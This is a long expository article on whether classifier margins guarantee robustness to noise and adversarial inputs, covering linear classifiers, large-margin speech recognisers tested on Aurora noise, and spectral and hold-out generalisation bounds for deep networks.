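# Margin-based guarantees for the robustness of deep classifiers to shifted and adversarial inputs

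## Two kinds of margin and two kinds of input failure

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a recording, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers compute a score for every class and choose the class with the highest score. In a deep network, which is a long chain of simple functions called layers, the last layer produces these scores, often called logits. The margin is, loosely, the room a classifier has before its answer changes. A large margin on the training data tends to go with fewer errors on new data, and it also seems to help the classifier tolerate somewhat distorted inputs. Speech researchers of the 2000s built recognisers with this tolerance in mind. Whether a large margin guarantees such tolerance in deep networks depends on how the margin is measured, and researchers measure it in two ways that can disagree badly.

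The *score margin* is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. It is positive exactly when the classifier is right. In deployment the correct class is unknown, so the predicted class takes its place. The *input margin* is the distance from the input to the nearest point where the classifier's answer changes. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) contrast this distance in input space with the gap between the network's outputs in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*. Computing the score margin takes a single run of the network, but finding the input margin means searching through every possible change to the input. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) call the exact computation intractable for deep networks in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*.

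An input margin must also be stated with a norm, which is a measure of the size of a change. The two most common norms in this field are L2 and L-infinity, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the standard definitions. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L-infinity norm is the size of the largest single change. If 100 pixels of an image each change by 0.1, the L2 norm of the change is 1 and the L-infinity norm is 0.1. If one pixel changes by 1 and the rest stay the same, both norms are 1.

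### The linear case

A linear classifier with two classes needs only one number, the difference between the two scores. This difference has the form w·x + b, where w is a list of weights, x is the input and b is an offset. Its sign gives the class, and its absolute value is the score margin. For example, if w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 1), the difference is 9 + 4 − 5 = 8, so the score margin is also 8.

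The boundary between the classes is the line where the score is zero. It is perpendicular to w, so the shortest path from x to the boundary runs directly opposite to w. Lecture notes from Stanford's machine-learning course CS229 derive the length of this path by moving a distance d from x against the direction of w, setting the score at the new point to zero, and solving for d. The result is the score divided by the length of w. In the example, w has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so the L2 input margin is 8/5 = 1.6 and the nearest boundary point is (2.04, −0.28). For the L-infinity norm, the score is divided by the sum of the absolute weights, which is 7 here, so the input margin is about 1.14.

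Multiplying w and b by 10 raises the score of the same input to 80, so the score margin grows tenfold. The length of w also grows tenfold, to 50, so the distance stays at 1.6. The classifier gives every input the same answer as before.

This is why a support vector machine fixes the scale before it maximises the margin. Otherwise, the algorithm could keep increasing the score margin on the training data by doubling the weights. One remedy is to hold the length of w at 1, which makes score and distance equal. The usual remedy is to require the training example with the smallest score margin to have a score margin of exactly 1. Its distance from the boundary is then 1 divided by the length of w, so the shortest w gives the widest gap. *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) therefore defines the optimal boundary as the one that minimises w·w under fixed constraints on the scores.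 Stanford's textbook chapter *Support vector machines* calls the resulting gap a "classification safety margin" because a slight error of measurement will not push a document across the boundary. For a linear classifier, this is true as long as the error is smaller than the document's distance from the boundary.

### Why a deep network's score is not a distance

The rescaling trick also works on a deep network. Multiplying the weights and offsets of the last layer by 10 makes every score margin ten times larger but doesn't change any answer, so the input margins stay the same. A score margin of 80 in one network and 8 in another is therefore no evidence about which network has the larger input margin.

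Distances measured inside the network also depend on an arbitrary scale. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) distinguishes margins in the outputs, in the hidden layers and in the input. Measuring in the hidden layers is convenient because the last layer is linear in the features it receives, so the distance formula applies there. However, *Margin-Based Regularization and Selective Sampling in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out that training can enlarge the last-layer margin merely by scaling up the features, and its method divides by the length of the longest feature vector in the current batch to prevent this. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) gives a sharper example for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying the weights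 of one layer by a constant and dividing those of the next by the same constant changes the distances measured between the two layers without changing any of the network's answers.

Rescaling a network multiplies all its score margins by the same factor, so it preserves the order in which the network ranks inputs by score margin, as *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) observes. But this ranking does not always match the ranking by distance from the boundary. For example, a classifier might take a single number x and give a score of 100x when x is positive and x when x is negative, so that its boundary is at zero. The input 0.1 has a score margin of 10 and lies 0.1 from the boundary, while the input −2 has a score margin of only 2 but lies twenty times farther away. The rankings differ because the score is much steeper on the positive side, even though the scale is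 the same for both inputs.

A standard measure of a function's steepness is its *Lipschitz constant*, the largest factor by which the function can amplify a change in its input. Formally, the Lipschitz constant of f is the smallest K for which ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ K‖u − v‖ holds for all inputs u and v. In the linear example, the constant is 5 in the L2 norm before the rescaling and 50 after it, so the score divided by the constant is 1.6 both times. In a deep network, the steepness varies from place to place and this quotient no longer equals the distance, but a suitable version of it can still serve as a proven lower bound on the distance, called the certified radius.

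*Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) treats an input's distance from the boundary as proportional to its highest score, citing earlier work for the claim that the two typically grow together. This cannot be strictly true, because adding 100 to every score changes the highest score without moving any boundary, but there is some evidence for the tendency. Ngnawé and colleagues took 32 image classifiers trained to resist attack and estimated the L-infinity input margin of 10,000 test images by searching for the nearest change that flips the answer. They then compared the ranking by input margin with the ranking by score margin. The rank correlation (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) ranged from 0.28 to 0.85. Ties aside, the score margin put about 64% of image pairs in the right order for the worst network and more than 92% for the best. The two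 lowest correlations, 0.28 and 0.43, came from networks whose training methods aimed to enlarge the input margin, which is a problem for using the score as a substitute for that margin. Even with a correlation of 1, the score margin would give only the order of the inputs' distances from the boundary, not the distances themselves.

### Adversarial inputs and distribution shift

An *adversarial input* is an input that somebody has deliberately changed, within a stated limit, to make the classifier err. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) recount in *Lipschitz Thinking* that Biggio and colleagues showed such inputs could evade support vector machines and neural networks, and that Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers. Xu and colleagues describe a partly trained network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. It classified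 85% of unaltered images correctly, but its accuracy was 0% against an attacker who could shift each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range. Although the network had a positive score margin on most of the images, it had almost no input margin on any of them.

A speech recogniser fits the same scheme if each whole transcript counts as a class. *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack* (2025) constructs changes to a recording that make the recogniser DeepSpeech produce a transcript of the attacker's choosing, and describes such changes as imperceptible. However, Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, notes that attacks that work when played through a loudspeaker in a room are typically audible to people. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) instead alters features extracted from the speech and has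 a neural network rebuild the sound, so the changes to the waveform need not be small. The result misled several versions of the recogniser Whisper, while human listeners transcribed it with a word error rate of 5.47%. A guarantee about small changes to the waveform may not cover that attack, even if the result sounds harmless.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the source of the training data and that of the data met in use, and it can occur without an attacker. Ngnawé and colleagues mention the example of CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of the CIFAR-10 images that shows the same objects under different conditions. Distribution shift would also occur if a speech recogniser were trained on people reading aloud in a quiet studio and then used in a moving car, with engine noise and passengers who speak another dialect.

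The two failures differ in the size of the change to the input and in whether anyone searched for it. An attacker searches for the worst change within a small limit, and Brau and colleagues remark that chance rarely produces such a change unless the disturbance is large. Engine noise involves no search, but it can be far larger than any limit an attacker would accept. A new speaker is an even harder case, because her recording is not an altered copy of an earlier one, so there is no original from which to measure a distance.

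### Three claims, and what makes a guarantee formal

People say that a classifier with a large margin "generalises" or "is robust", but either phrase can refer to claims that have little to do with each other.

The oldest claim is low average error on new data drawn at random from the same source. Cortes and Vapnik report such a bound for a support vector machine that separates its training data without error. The machine's expected error on a test example is at most the expected number of support vectors (the training points that determine the boundary) divided by the number of training points. The bound does not cover test examples that somebody has tampered with.

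A different claim is that the answer stays the same near one input. Brau and colleagues call a classifier ε-robust at x if every input within distance ε of x receives the same answer as x. If the classifier is wrong at x, this property only guarantees the same wrong answer nearby. A classifier that answers "cat" to everything has an infinite input margin everywhere and, on ten equally common classes, an error of 90%. The CIFAR-10 network with 85% and 0% has the reverse combination of lower error and small input margins, so neither claim implies the other.

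The recogniser in the car must have low error on data from another source. Stability near single inputs would ensure this in the special case where every new input is a slightly changed copy of an input that the classifier gets right, and the change preserves the true class and is smaller than the input margin at the original. The argument that a large margin absorbs a mismatch between training and test conditions relies on something like this case. A theorem about margins cannot establish whether real shifts resemble it, because that depends on the data.

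A guarantee for any of these claims is formal if it comes with stated assumptions, a stated set of inputs and a proof. The linear example allows one. Assume the classifier has w = (3, 4) and b = −5, and let the set contain every input at an L2 distance of less than 1.6 from (3, 1). The score at (3, 1) is 8, and a change of size d alters it by at most 5d, which is less than 8 for every input in the set. The score therefore stays positive, and the answer cannot change. The proof covers infinitely many inputs without testing any of them.

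Testing against known perturbations, by contrast, gives no guarantee about untested ones. Brau and colleagues stress this point, and add that many defences that looked sound under one attack failed under a better search. A successful attack gives an upper bound on the input margin, while a proof gives a lower bound. If an attack succeeds with a change of size 0.5 and a proof shows that no change below 0.2 can succeed, the margin is between 0.2 and 0.5. Closing that gap takes a lot of computation, because deciding exactly whether a ReLU network gives the same answer for all inputs within a given distance is an NP-complete problem, and no efficient general method is known for such problems.

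## Large-margin speech recognisers tested in noise

Most speech recognisers of the 2000s were hidden Markov models (HMMs), not deep networks. Several groups trained them for large margins, as in support vector machines, and some then tested them in noise. Because an HMM is mathematically simpler than a deep network, one can trace its margin from the score back to the recogniser's features, and from there to the sound.

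### How the recogniser scores a transcription

An HMM recogniser first cuts a recording into short frames and turns each frame into a list of numbers, called features, that describe its sound. Gales, Watanabe and Fosler-Lussier (2012), in *Structured Discriminative Models for Speech Recognition*, give the example of "the dog chased the cat", which takes 3.42 seconds to say. At one frame every 10 milliseconds, that makes 342 lists of features. The recogniser must infer the sentence from these lists without knowing which frames belong to which word.

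The model treats speech as a sequence of hidden states, typically three for each speech sound. Each state has a probability distribution over features, usually a mixture of Gaussians (bell curves in several dimensions). A path assigns one state to every frame. Its score is the log-probability of its steps from state to state plus, for every frame, the log-probability of the features under that frame's state. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best path without scoring every path. A language model adds a term for how likely the sentence is regardless of the audio, and the recogniser outputs the sentence with the highest total.

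The score margin of a recording is the total score of the correct transcription minus that of the highest-scoring wrong one. Each total is a sum over frames, so small leads in each frame can add up to a large score margin in a long recording.

### Sha and Saul's training rule

Conventional training chooses the parameters that make the training recordings most probable given their correct transcriptions, and ignores how well the wrong transcriptions would score. In 2006, Sha and Saul, in *Large Margin Hidden Markov Models for Automatic Speech Recognition*, proposed to train for a lead over the wrong ones. In the simplest form of their model, state s has a centre μ, an offset θ and a matrix Ψ that sets how heavily a deviation in each direction counts. A frame with features x then costs

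(x − μ)ᵀ Ψ (x − μ) + θ,

which is a weighted squared distance from the centre plus the offset. The score D(X, s) of a state sequence s on a recording X is the sum of the log-probabilities of its steps minus the sum of these costs. If y is the correct sequence, the training rule is

D(X, y) − D(X, s) ≥ H(s, y) for every wrong sequence s,

where H(s, y) is the number of frames that s labels wrongly. A rival with one wrong frame has to trail by at least 1, and a rival with 50 wrong frames by at least 50.

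With 48 possible labels, a recording of 300 frames has 48³⁰⁰ label sequences, so there are far too many rivals to check one by one. Sha and Saul therefore replace all the conditions with a single, slightly stricter one. It uses the logarithm of a sum of exponentials over the rivals, which is never smaller than the value for the strongest rival and can be computed efficiently with a variant of a standard HMM recursion. Training recordings may break this condition, but those that do add a penalty to the training objective.

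As with the linear classifier, the rule alone does not determine the scale. The training objective therefore also penalises the sum of the diagonal entries of the Ψ matrices, much as a support vector machine minimises the length of its weight vector.

Sha and Saul tested the method on TIMIT, a collection of recordings with phonetic labels, using about 1.2 million training frames of 39 features each. They aligned each recogniser's string of speech sounds with the correct one and counted substitutions, deletions and insertions as errors. With eight Gaussian components per state, conventional training gave an error rate of 32.7% and large-margin training 28.2%. With one component, the rates were 40.1% and 31.2%, so the smallest large-margin model did better than the largest conventional one. Large-margin training on separate frames instead of whole sequences gave 31.0% with eight components,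 so more than half of the improvement at that size came from comparing whole sequences.

The test recordings came from the same collection as the training recordings, without added noise, so the experiment measures average error on new data from the same source. Sha and Saul believe that a margin proportional to the number of wrong labels makes generalisation more robust, but they do not test this when training and test conditions differ. They also mention a comparison in which their method beat two older ways of training against wrong transcriptions. One possible reason they suggest is the form of the margin, and the other, which is unrelated to margins, is that their optimisation problem has no spurious local minima.

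### Soft margin estimation and the tolerance region

Jinyu Li, Chin-Hui Lee and colleagues made the argument about mismatch explicit with *soft margin estimation*, a method for training HMMs. The method sets a target margin and penalises every training recording whose lead falls short of it. It is "soft" because it allows some recordings to fall short. The objective trades the penalties against the size of the target, following a bound on test risk from statistical learning theory. In *Soft margin estimation for automatic speech recognition*, Li (2008) reduced the word error rate from 5.06% to 3.81% on a task with a 5,000-word vocabulary and text from the *Wall Street Journal*.

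*On a Generalization of Margin-Based Discriminative Training to Robust Speech Recognition* extends the case to noisy speech. It starts from the stated belief that the margin surrounds the training samples with a tolerance region, so the recogniser can still decide correctly when test samples differ from the training samples by an amount well within that region.

Large-margin training is appealing partly because engineers need not know the noise in advance. If they know a recogniser will be used in a car, they can add car noise to the training data, but this does not help with unforeseen noise. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2010), in *A Study on the Generalization Capability of Acoustic Models for Robust Speech Recognition*, hope that a larger margin gives some tolerance "without a detailed knowledge about the distortion mechanisms".

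The theory behind soft margin estimation does not guarantee this tolerance, because it assumes that training and test data come from the same source. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that noise violates this assumption, and argue instead from its effect on the log-likelihoods, which are the frame scores of the HMM. If noise reduces the correct transcription's lead without eliminating it, the answer stays correct. This is true of any classifier by the definition of a score margin, so the argument is informative only if we also know how much a given noise can reduce the lead. A training rule that enlarges the lead may also make it more sensitive to noise.

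### Word errors on Aurora-2 and Aurora-3

The main test was Aurora-2, a set of spoken digit strings with noise added digitally at fixed signal-to-noise ratios, measured in decibels (dB). At 20 dB the speech has 100 times the energy of the noise, at 15 dB about 32 times, and at 0 dB the two are equal. At −5 dB, the lowest ratio in the set, the noise has about three times the energy of the speech. A recogniser can be trained on clean recordings only, so that every noisy test differs from the training data, or on a mixture of clean and noisy recordings, which is called multi-condition training.

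*On a Generalization of Margin-Based Discriminative Training to Robust Speech Recognition* reports that, after clean training, soft margin estimation cut word errors by more than 50% in the clean, 20 dB and 15 dB tests. These are relative reductions, so a fall from 2% to 1% counts as much as a fall from 60% to 30%. The paper presents the result as evidence that the margin helps under adverse conditions. However, errors also fell by more than 50% in the clean test, where there was no added noise for a margin to protect against. A recogniser that had simply learned the digits better would produce a similar pattern, keeping most of its improvement in light noise.

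The gain over multi-condition training was only slight. This suggests that a larger margin and training on noisy speech remove many of the same errors, and that the margin adds little when such training is possible. The result is still compatible with the margin helping against unforeseen noise, since a recogniser trained on clean speech has not been exposed to any of the test noises.

Heavier noise reduced the benefit. Li gives an overall error reduction of around 30% on Aurora-2 relative to the clean-trained baseline. If that figure averages over the noise levels and comes from a similar system, the reductions in heavy noise must have been well below 50%. Xiao and colleagues report the same decline on Aurora-2 and on Aurora-3, another set of digit strings. Soft margin estimation improved recognition significantly when training and test conditions matched and when the mismatch was low or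 medium, but the improvement was relatively small under severe mismatch. This pattern is consistent with a tolerance region of limited size, but also with many other explanations, since severe noise can destroy the information that any recogniser needs.

*A study on hidden Markov model's generalization capability for speech recognition* comes closer to testing the mechanism, because it reports the margin as well as the errors. It compares soft margin estimation with minimum classification error training, an older method that minimises a smoothed count of training mistakes. Both methods enlarged the margin on Aurora-2, soft margin estimation moderately more, and both made recognition more robust even under significant mismatch. But both also train the model against wrong transcriptions, which could improve robustness independently of the margin, and comparing the two methods cannot separate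 this effect from that of the margin.

The same study then added mean and variance normalisation, which shifts and rescales each feature to give it the same average and spread in every recording. Both training methods worked even better with it. The best system combined normalisation with soft margin estimation and made about 28% fewer errors than a baseline with normalisation alone. Xiao and colleagues likewise found that the two techniques complement each other. This fits the tolerance argument reasonably well, because normalisation brings the test features closer to the training features and leaves less mismatch for the margin to absorb. The best results therefore depended on reducing the mismatch directly.

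Results from another research group give separate figures for each noise level. Zhang and Gales, in *Kernelized Log Linear Models for Continuous Speech Recognition*, started from HMMs trained on 8,440 clean recordings and adjusted their parameters to the test noise, using a noise model estimated from the data. They then fed the HMMs' log-likelihoods into a log-linear model, which scores a sentence as a weighted sum of features, and trained the weights in different ways. Conditional likelihood training raises the probability of the correct sentence given the recording, while margin training requires a lead over each wrong sentence. A further version used a polynomial kernel, which lets the score depend on products of features. The word error rates on the first of the three Aurora-2 test sets were:

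| Signal-to-noise ratio | Adjusted HMM | Log-linear, likelihood training | Log-linear, margin training | Margin training with polynomial kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 1.7% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| 15 dB | 2.4% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| 10 dB | 4.4% | 3.5% | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| 5 dB | 11.2% | 8.9% | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| 0 dB | 29.6% | 24.9% | 24.1% | 23.8% |

The best system's relative reduction in error over the adjusted HMM shrinks steadily as the noise grows, from about 35% at 20 dB to about 20% at 0 dB. Most of the reduction came from the change of model. At 0 dB, the log-linear model with likelihood training lowered the error from 29.6% to 24.9%, and margin training lowered it by only another 0.8 points. Zhang and Gales also used this test set to tune their systems, so its figures may be slightly optimistic. On the other two sets, margin training lowered the average error from 7.7% to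 7.3% and from 8.3% to 8.0%. Margin training therefore helped, but by much less than a comparison with the original HMM would suggest.

### From the score to the features

Much of this work describes margins as distances but uses differences between scores, whereas a tolerance region in the ordinary sense would need a distance between inputs. Sha and Saul define the margin of an example as its distance to the nearest decision boundary, but their training rule constrains a difference between scores. Zhang and Gales also describe a distance, but between the log-probabilities of two sentences. Jiang, Li and Liu (2006), in *Large Margin Hidden Markov Models for Speech Recognition*, explicitly define the margin as a difference of log scores, though they also describe their aim as moving the boundary away from the training samples.

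For simple HMM states, the distance from an input to the decision boundary can be calculated. For example, two classes might have a single feature x, centres at 0 and 4, and unit precision (Ψ = 1). With the offsets omitted, each class's score is minus the squared distance from x to its centre. At x = 0.5, the first class scores −0.25 and the second −12.25, so the score margin is 12. In general the margin is 16 − 8x, which falls by 8 per unit of x, so it reaches zero after a change of 12/8 = 1.5, at the midpoint x = 2. Any smaller change to the feature leaves the classification unchanged, so 1.5 is a certified radius in feature space.

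The score margin alone does not determine the radius. Moving the centres apart to −10 and 14 raises the score margin at x = 0.5 from 12 to 72, but the boundary stays at 2 and the radius at 1.5. Jiang and colleagues prove that training can also raise the score margin without limit in HMMs with Gaussian states. If two competing models have the same variance, the score margin is linear in the feature, and training can keep increasing its slope. If the variances differ, the score margin is a parabola, and training can keep raising it by moving the vertex away. Maximising the margin therefore has no solution without further constraints, so they limit the slope and the position of the vertex.

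A certified radius also requires a limit on the slope. Suppose every state in Sha and Saul's model has unit precision in all directions and no two centres are more than Δ apart. In each frame that a rival labels wrongly, the lead over it has a slope of at most 2Δ. Over H such frames, the squares of the slopes add, so the slope over the whole recording is at most 2Δ√H in the L2 norm. The training rule requires a lead of at least H, so the features must move by at least H/(2Δ√H) = √H/(2Δ) before the lead disappears. This distance is smallest when H = 1, so every recording that satisfies the rule has a certified radius of at least 1/(2Δ).

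With Δ = 4, the radius for the entire recording is 0.125, which is rather small, although a recording with leads larger than the rule requires would have a larger radius. Real states also have different precisions, so the slope changes from place to place and the calculation needs more care. The rule applies to training recordings, so for a new recording one would have to compute the leads using the predicted transcription in place of the unknown correct one.

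In *Model-Based Margin Estimation for Hidden Markov Model Learning and Generalization*, Siniscalchi, Li and Lee point out a related weakness, which is that the margin in speech recognition is often set by hand, with "no explicit relationship with the HMM parameters". They instead relate the margin to the divergence between the distributions of competing states, which measures how different the distributions are. They report that the resulting quantity is a good indicator of a recogniser's quality without a separate test set. However, it describes the states and not the position of any one recording. In the example above, moving the centres from 0 and 4 to −10 and 14 also increases the divergence, but not the distance from x = 0.5 to the boundary.

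### From the features to the sound

Noise changes the sound, and its effect on the features is very uneven. Most recognisers of the period computed their features from the logarithm of the energy in each frame. The energies of speech and unrelated noise add, on average, before the recogniser takes the logarithm. Zhang and Gales adjust their HMMs with a formula that also adds the noise inside the logarithm.

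Adding noise with energy 0.01 to a quiet frame with energy 0.0001 raises the frame's energy to 0.0101, about 101 times its original value, so its log energy rises by 4.6. Adding the same noise to a loud frame with energy 1.0 raises its energy to 1.01 and its log energy by only 0.01. The noise therefore changes the quiet frame's log energy about 460 times as much as the loud frame's. If log energy were the feature in the example with centres at 0 and 4, the quiet frame's change would be about three times the radius of 1.5, and the loud frame's would be less than one per cent of it.

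With a radius of 1.5 in log energy, the guarantee depends on the ratio of noise to speech in each frame, so no single noise level is safe for all frames. Noise of energy N raises the log energy of a frame with energy E by log(1 + N/E), which is less than 1.5 as long as N is less than about 3.5 times E. This permits noise energy of up to about 3.5 in the loud frame, only 0.00035 in the quiet frame, and almost none in a silent frame, where E is close to zero.

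The signal-to-noise ratios in Aurora-2 are not enough to answer this question, because each one describes a whole recording. In the example, the noise is 20 dB below the speech in the loud frame but 20 dB above it in the quiet frame. A recording with a high overall ratio can therefore contain frames whose features the noise has shifted very far.

Normalisation removes part of the problem. If a microphone makes everything ten times as energetic, every log energy rises by 2.3, and subtracting the average cancels the change exactly. Added noise is harder to remove because it raises the log energy of quiet frames more than that of loud ones. A third frame with energy 0.01 would have a log energy exactly halfway between those of the other two. After the same noise is added, it would be only about 15% of the way up from the quietest frame to the loudest. Shifting and rescaling a feature cannot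 change such relative positions, so normalisation cannot remove this distortion, and the margin has to be large enough to tolerate it.

None of this rules out a guarantee about sound, but one would require a calculation for each recording, which the margin-training papers did not report. Neither Sha and Saul nor Zhang and Gales compute a radius for the features or the waveform. The published summaries of the soft-margin experiments give error rates and, in *A study on hidden Markov model's generalization capability for speech recognition*, a comparison of margins. Error rates on fixed noises do not guarantee anything about other noises, and the Aurora noises were not chosen to mislead the recogniser, unlike those used in attacks on modern speech systems.

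Aurora-2 would have allowed a more direct test of the tolerance region, because each noisy recording has a clean original. One could measure how far the noise moves a recording's features, estimate how far the original lies from the nearest boundary, and compare the two distances. If margin training works as its proponents believed, then for many of the recordings it newly recognises correctly, the original should have been closer to the boundary than the noise displacement before margin training and farther away afterwards. An average word error rate cannot distinguish these recordings from ones where the new boundary just happens to lie on the right side of the noisy features.

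## Theorems about unseen data from the same source

Since the 1990s, statisticians have proved bounds on a classifier's error that tighten as its score margins grow, and speech researchers have designed training methods around them. These bounds apply to the average error on new data from the same source as the training data.

### The form of a margin bound

Suppose someone fixes a classifier before seeing any data and then tests it on n random examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its true error exceeds its observed error by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). A training algorithm, however, uses the examples to pick a classifier that does well on them. Some classifiers do well by luck, so a proof has to cover every classifier the algorithm could have picked.

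For a finite set of classifiers, one can add up these chances. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that the allowance for luck then grows with the square root of log|H|/n, where |H| is the number of classifiers and n is the number of training examples. A network with a million 32-bit weights is one of 2^32,000,000 possible networks. With 50,000 training examples, the allowance is about 15, or 1,500%, which is useless because no error rate exceeds 100%.

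Margins help because they make many of these networks interchangeable. If an example has a score margin of 10, changing every score by less than 5 cannot alter the answer, so networks with nearly equal scores can count as one. The resulting bounds have the form

true error ≤ (share of training examples with score margin at most γ) + C/(γ√n) + a small allowance for an unlucky sample,

where C measures the complexity of the network and γ is a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the first term larger and the second smaller. For example, if 1% of the training examples have margins below 5 and 4% have margins below 10, and the second term is 8% at a threshold of 5, then the two terms add up to 9% at 5 and 8% at 10.

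Soft margin estimation takes its objective from a bound of this kind, as *Approximate Test Risk Bound Minimization through Soft Margin Estimation* explains. The penalties in the objective correspond to the bound's first term, and the part that favours a larger target margin corresponds to the second. *Approximate test risk minimization through soft margin estimation* contrasts the method with most others, which reduce only the error on the training data. But because the method minimises an approximation to the bound, the resulting recogniser has no proven error rate.

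### The spectral bound for deep networks

For a deep network, the difficult part is choosing C. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, define the *spectral complexity* of a network with L layers as

R = (ρ₁s₁ · … · ρ_L s_L) × ((b₁/s₁)^(2/3) + … + (b_L/s_L)^(2/3))^(3/2).

Here s is the spectral norm of a layer's weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector, and ρ is the Lipschitz constant of the nonlinear function after it, which is 1 for ReLU. Luo and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant of a chain of functions is at most the product of their separate constants, so the first bracket is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. The second bracket measures how far the weights are from reference matrices fixed in advance, such as all zeros. After the reference is subtracted from the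 weight matrix, b is the sum of the lengths of each unit's list of incoming weights.

The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples, every network and every threshold γ satisfy

true error ≤ (share of training examples with score margin at most γ) + Õ(‖X‖ R ln W/(γn) + √(ln(1/δ)/n)).

‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of the training inputs. If each input has length B, ‖X‖ equals B√n, which gives the 1/√n in the general form. W is the width of the widest layer, counting the input as a layer, and Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors.

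If the references are zero, rescaling the last layer changes R and the score margins by the same factor, so R/γ does not depend on the arbitrary scale of the scores. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a bound containing γ would not be valid without a correction for this scale.

The bound is large even for a network whose layers cannot lengthen a vector. Suppose a network has 1,024 inputs, four layers of 1,024 units and ten outputs, and every s is 1, so no layer can lengthen a vector. If every unit's incoming weights have length 1, the second bracket is about 8,300. With 60,000 training inputs of length 10 and a threshold of 10, the complexity term is about 34, or 3,400%, before the logarithms and constants are included.

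Bartlett and colleagues used the bound to compare networks rather than to certify an error rate. They trained AlexNet, an image network, on CIFAR-10 with the real labels and again with random ones. The raw score margins looked similar, but once divided by the spectral complexity, the margins for random labels were clearly smaller. The network's Lipschitz constant also kept growing after the gap between test and training error had levelled off, and dividing by the margin removed this growth. The normalised margin therefore followed the difficulty of the task in these experiments. However, *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) notes that norm-based bounds can even move in the opposite direction from the true error.

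Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, computed a different norm-based bound, by Galanti and colleagues, for two ordinary networks. For a network with a test error of 0.5% on MNIST (handwritten digits), the bound was about 314 million %. For a CIFAR-10 network with a test error of 5.84%, it was 3.8 × 10²¹ %. Bazinet and colleagues attribute these large values to the usual training objective, which keeps increasing the size of the weights.

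### The dispute over uniform convergence

A loose bound might still explain why networks succeed if it shrank with more data as the error does. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested this on MNIST using five-layer networks with 1,024 units per layer. They trained each network until 99% of its training examples had a score margin of at least 10. The test error fell roughly as m^(−0.43), where m is the number of training examples, but the spectral bound grew at least as fast as m^0.68. With sixteen times as much data, the error would fall by a factor of about 3.3 while the bound rose by a factor of about 6.6. The bound grew mainly because the product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to m. Training in these experiments updated the weights after every example, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

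Nagarajan and Kolter trace the problem to *uniform convergence*, the method of proving that training and true error are close for every classifier in a set at once. In their example, a linear classifier has almost no error, but no such proof can show this. Each input has a short part that reveals the class and a long part of D random numbers, with D much larger than m. One training step from zero weights sums the training inputs, each multiplied by the sign of its class. On a new input, the short part contributes 4 to the score margin and the random part almost nothing, so the classifier is almost always right. On a training input, the random part matches one of the terms in the sum and contributes about 32 more.

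Reversing the sign of the random part of every training input changes the score margins to about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets all of the inputs wrong. The reversed data set was exactly as likely as the original because the random numbers are symmetric around zero. A uniform convergence bound may exclude a small fraction of possible data sets, but it has to exclude the same ones for all classifiers. Each classifier has its own reversed set, so the bound still has to cover many of them. The smallest provable upper limit on the gap between training and true error is therefore close to 100%, even if the bound covers only classifiers that the algorithm would produce.

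They found the same effect in a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 ReLU units, trained to separate two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Its test error fell steadily as the training set grew. But when they moved every training point straight across to the other sphere, the network still assigned each point its original class, so it misclassified all of them. Near the training points, its output was too stable in a direction where the true class changes.

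*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) argues that uniform convergence can fail to explain one particular algorithm on one particular source of data, even though in classical learning theory a problem is learnable only if uniform convergence holds. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their argument applies only to bounds that limit the gap in both directions, as existing techniques do, and that it does not rule out success for networks trained with an explicit penalty on their weights.

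In the linear example, the classifier without its random part has very few weights and a good bound. Nagarajan and Kolter show that uniform convergence cannot extend this bound to the full classifier. But one could extend it by counting how often the two classifiers disagree on fresh inputs, which requires no theory of complexity.

### Tighter bounds and the held-out test

Bazinet and colleagues do this for deep networks. They train a simpler substitute, bound its error, and add a bound on how often it disagrees with the original network on unlabelled inputs kept out of training. Their best bounds are 1.79% on MNIST and 17.36% on CIFAR-10, for the same networks on which the norm-based bound was millions of per cent or more. To get these figures, they trained the substitute on a random part of the training data and tested it on the rest, so the improvement comes from held-out data, not from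 a sharper measure of complexity.

In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) obtain an error bound of 12.4% on CIFAR-10. They leave out one fifth of the training data at a time, retrain the network, and classify each left-out image by a vote among its nearest neighbours in the last hidden layer. Their bound adds the error of this vote, its disagreement with the retrained network, and the disagreement between the retrained and the original network. They place their proof in the hold-out tradition, and it does not use margins.

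A simpler version of that tradition tests a finished classifier on fresh labelled examples. If it gets 95% of 10,000 right, Hoeffding's inequality allows for an error of √(ln 20/20,000), or 1.2 percentage points, at 95% confidence, so the true accuracy is at least about 93.8%. An exact binomial calculation, which Bazinet and colleagues use for their disagreement term, raises this bound to about 94.6%. Neither calculation involves the network's size, weights or margins, because nobody used the 10,000 examples to choose the classifier.

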